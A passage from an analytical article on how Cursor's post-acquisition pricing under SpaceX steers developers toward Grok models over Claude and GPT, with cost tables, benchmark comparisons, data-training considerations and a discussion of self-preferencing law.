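| Cursor Ultra (legacy) | $200 | $400 | $2.00 |
| X Subscription Premium | $30 | $0 | $0 |
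| X Subscription Ultra | $200 | $0 | $0 |

GitHub evidently worries about costs too. It divides each allowance into base credits, which match the fee and never change, and a "flex allotment", which it can adjust as AI prices change. If GitHub removed the flex allotment, a Copilot Pro subscriber would still get $10 of usage for the $10 fee.

Cost seems to explain why SpaceXSI charges for Claude by the token, but not why it includes no Claude usage, since GitHub also pays for outside models and still includes an allowance.

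GitHub is an imperfect comparison, because Microsoft builds some of its own models and has close ties to OpenAI. Microsoft may also be taking losses on Copilot to win customers. Still, a Copilot subscriber can spend the allowance on Claude.

Google is closer to SpaceXSI's position because it makes Gemini, and its AI Ultra plan also lets subscribers use Claude within their quota. The subscriber mentioned earlier switched to Gemini after reaching the limit. A company can therefore push people toward its own model while still including an allowance for a rival's. SpaceXSI has gone further than Google by charging separately for Claude and OpenAI models.

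GitHub also influences which model people use, but more mildly. It gives subscribers a 10% discount on model costs when they let Copilot choose the model.

### Restrictions that save SpaceXSI no money

The Plus plan gives the best evidence of steering. SpaceXSI won't sell Plus subscribers Claude even at the full list price, or let them use their own API keys. Subscribers would be paying for the model in both cases, so the cost of Claude can't be the reason for either rule.

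The rules could be a way to sell upgrades, though. A Plus subscriber who wants Claude has to move to Premium, which costs $22 a month more. SpaceXSI would benefit from the upgrade even if it didn't care which model the customer used.

The Cursor Token Rate that teams pay is weaker evidence. Requests to Grok are exempt even though they presumably need much of the infrastructure that this fee pays for, which looks like favoritism. But Cursor can recover these costs from its margin on Grok and may have no margin on Claude. Cursor also exempts the cheapest third-party models, which it wouldn't need to do if it only wanted to penalize rivals.

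Auto's Cost mode is evidence for the cost explanation, because the weekly pool covers its requests even when they go to a third-party model. SpaceXSI is evidently willing to pay for a rival's model when Cursor can choose a cheap one, but the subscription no longer covers expensive ones that developers choose themselves.

Cursor started giving Grok better terms before the sale closed. In the forum thread *Grok 4.5 pricing for subscription plans*, Johnny_Lee1 asked which allowance the new model used. Staff answered that Cursor had just renamed its "Auto + Composer" pool the "First Party Models" pool and put Grok 4.5 in it. Cursor also doubled the included Grok 4.5 usage until 15 July and exempted the model from the Token Rate on Enterprise plans.

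So ownership can't be the whole explanation, although the two companies had already agreed on the purchase and were training models together. One customer in the thread welcomed the change as a new pool of tokens that should reduce overuse of Fable, Opus and GPT-5.5. That is only one person's reaction, but it's the one SpaceXSI would want if it hoped to move people to Grok.

### Grok's price against Claude and GPT

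SpaceX's AI unit and Cursor jointly introduced Grok 4.5 in July 2026. They built it for coding, work by agents and office tasks, according to Peers in *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor*. The company advertised it as a bargain at $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens.

The table shows what the afternoon of agent work from the first section, with 2 million input tokens and 100,000 output tokens, would cost at list prices. It leaves out caching to compare every model on the same basis. The prices for Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6 Luna and Opus 4.8 are from July, and the others are the more recent prices used earlier.

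| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Cost of the afternoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1 | $6 | $2.60 |
| Grok 4.5 | $2 | $6 | $4.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $2 | $10 | $5.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | $10.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $5 | $25 | $12.50 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | $20.00 |

At list prices, Grok 4.5 costs much less for this job than Opus or Fable, but only 40 cents less than Sonnet 5, and it costs $2 more than Luna.

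For a Premium subscriber with enough left in the weekly pool, the same work costs nothing extra with Grok, $5 with Sonnet 5 and $2.60 with Luna. The difference between Grok and Sonnet grows from 40 cents to $5, and Luna goes from cheaper than Grok to more expensive. The monthly fee covers the Grok usage, but the subscriber pays that fee whichever model they choose.

On a legacy plan, a subscriber with room in both pools could choose whichever model suited the job at no extra charge. A model's price affected only how quickly it used up the allowance. The new pricing charges separately for Claude and OpenAI models, which steers subscribers toward Grok whether or not SpaceXSI designed it to. The effect is strongest for Claude and GPT models that cost about the same as Grok, because a developer considering Fable already expects to pay much more.

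### Is Grok good enough to replace Claude?

When Grok 4.5 came out in July, its makers said it beat some OpenAI and Anthropic models on speed, price and performance, but not their largest and latest. Axios reported that Musk expected to overtake those soon. SpaceX has since released Grok 4.6 and 4.7, and Anthropic and OpenAI have also released stronger models, so that comparison is out of date.

The Information headlined its August report on Musk's first address to Cursor's staff "Grok Is Falling Behind", which suggests he was less confident in private. Earlier that month, Musk had told investors that Grok 5 would be out by the end of the year. SpaceX planned to train it on all the data the company had produced over about 25 years, which Musk thought would make it by far the best engineer of any model. It isn't obvious that data from building rockets would help much with web development.

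Composer 2.5, Cursor's other main model, had a similar record. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the model finished third behind Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on several independent coding tests. It came out ahead on Cursor's own test, CursorBench, when all the models ran at default settings.

Cursor had trained Composer for that environment. If Composer chose the wrong tool call (an instruction to run a program, such as a file search) during training, the team added a hint about better choices and used the corrected answer to teach the model. The team also used 25 times as many artificial tasks as for the previous version. In one kind, the model had to delete a feature from an application, and a test then checked that the rest still worked.

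A model trained this way could do better in Cursor than its scores on general tests suggest, though a company's own test is weaker evidence than an independent one. Developers can test this cheaply by giving Grok or Composer a job that Claude has already done well. If the result is as good, they don't need to pay for Claude on similar jobs.

SpaceXSI has more reason to steer developers toward Grok if Grok is weaker at coding than other models. If it were clearly the best, developers would choose it without a free pool. But free usage won't matter much to developers who lose hours to bad answers, which limits how far SpaceXSI can steer them.

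### Why keep selling Claude?

SpaceX bought Cursor mainly to reach businesses. SpaceX (2026) said in its second-quarter results that it made the purchase "to accelerate the AI enterprise opportunity". Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, told analysts on the August call that the company looked forward to integrating the two engineering teams and benefiting from "a combined sales capability". She also said that businesses had responded well to Grok 4.5 and that token use of the company's models had tripled after the release.

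Shareholders on the same call asked about a joint product roadmap, but Musk declined to discuss it while regulators were still reviewing the deal. The first joint product appears to have been Grok Bot, according to Constellation Research. It launched in August in plans starting at $120 a month, and SpaceXSI now includes it in the $30 Premium plan.

These statements are about selling Grok and Cursor together, and none includes a promise to keep other companies' models in the editor. SpaceXSI and Cursor's actions are more encouraging. Individuals pay no markup on Claude, Cursor has continued to add new Claude models, and in November it still recommended Claude Opus and GPT-5.6 Sol for complex tasks. A company that wanted to remove its rivals' models would be unlikely to recommend them for the hardest work.

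Another good reason to keep Claude is that some businesses have already approved Anthropic as a supplier and built their workflows around its models. If Cursor dropped Claude, these businesses could move to Copilot or Claude Code, and SpaceX would lose customers it had paid $60 billion to reach.

SpaceX already launches rival satellite networks, and Musk told analysts that it does so for "the same price we charge everyone". But SpaceX used most of the capacity it launched in the first half of 2026 for its own Starlink satellites. Cursor may be heading for a similar arrangement, with rival models available at the ordinary price while Grok handles most of the work. An important difference is that satellite companies pay SpaceX for launches, while Cursor has to pay Anthropic for Claude.

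SpaceX may still profit when a Cursor user chooses Claude, because Anthropic rents computing capacity from SpaceX. Some of those requests could run on SpaceX's hardware. This gives SpaceX a reason to tolerate Claude in Cursor, although it presumably earns more when the user chooses Grok.

The three motives are therefore quite compatible. A developer who uses Grok for routine edits and pays extra for another model on the occasional hard problem costs SpaceXSI little and has no need to leave Cursor. SpaceXSI can keep the editor open to other companies' models because customers pay the full cost of Claude, and the charge also encourages them to try Grok first.

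The motives conflict on the Plus plan. Letting Plus subscribers use their own keys would make Cursor more open, and SpaceXSI wouldn't have to pay for the models. SpaceXSI chose not to allow this, so openness seems to matter less to it than moving people to Grok or up to Premium. The motives could also conflict if Grok improved, because SpaceXSI would lose less by making Claude harder to use once most customers were happy with Grok.

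### What SpaceXSI could learn from coding sessions

Steering developers towards Grok could improve the model as well as increase its sales. Sacra's *SpaceX Buys Cursor to Own AI Stack* pointed out that a code editor reveals what developers ask for, which edits they accept and where the model fails. PitchBook also expected SpaceX to use Cursor's usage data, coding data and engineers to improve Grok, which it described as lagging.

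Sessions with Grok would probably be the most useful for training Grok. If it repeatedly edits the wrong file, SpaceXSI's engineers can look for the cause and create training tasks to correct it. Sessions with Claude also show what developers want, but Anthropic could object if SpaceXSI trained Grok on Claude's outputs, as OpenAI objected to distillation of its models. SpaceXSI can use Grok's outputs without that obstacle, so each developer who switches from Claude to Grok could give it better training material.

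Both analyses describe what SpaceX might want from the data, but not what customers have agreed to. How much data SpaceXSI may use depends on Cursor's terms and on each customer's settings, especially Privacy Mode. Customers can opt out of training for Grok Bot, which uses Cursor's login system and privacy settings. Developers who work on confidential code have reason to check these settings before they switch to Grok to save money.

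### Is this self-preferencing?

Self-preferencing means that a platform's owner favors its own product over competing products on the platform. In the best-known case, the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for placing results from its own shopping service above those of competing price-comparison services in its search engine. The EU's highest court upheld the fine in 2024.

SpaceXSI clearly favors Grok, in the everyday sense of the word, through the weekly pool, the team fee, the limits on Plus and Cursor Router's dependence on Grok 4.6.

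If SpaceXSI is favoring its own models in Cursor, that isn't necessarily illegal. Many companies favor their own products, and supermarkets often put their own brands on the best shelves. Competition authorities usually object only when a company has so much market power that customers and rivals can't easily avoid it. Developers can get Claude through Claude Code, GPT through Codex, and both through Copilot, so it would be hard to argue that Anthropic needs Cursor to reach them.

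The prices also make this a weaker case than Google's. Anthropic sets Claude's price, and SpaceXSI passes it on to individuals without a markup. A complaint about the team fee or the ban on personal keys in Plus would have a better chance, because those are SpaceXSI's own rules.

SpaceX needed regulators' approval for the purchase. Musk said on 4 August that the purchase had cleared almost all of the regulatory hurdles, and it took effect on 14 August. SpaceXSI didn't announce the pricing until October, so the deal's completion doesn't mean regulators have approved the pricing.
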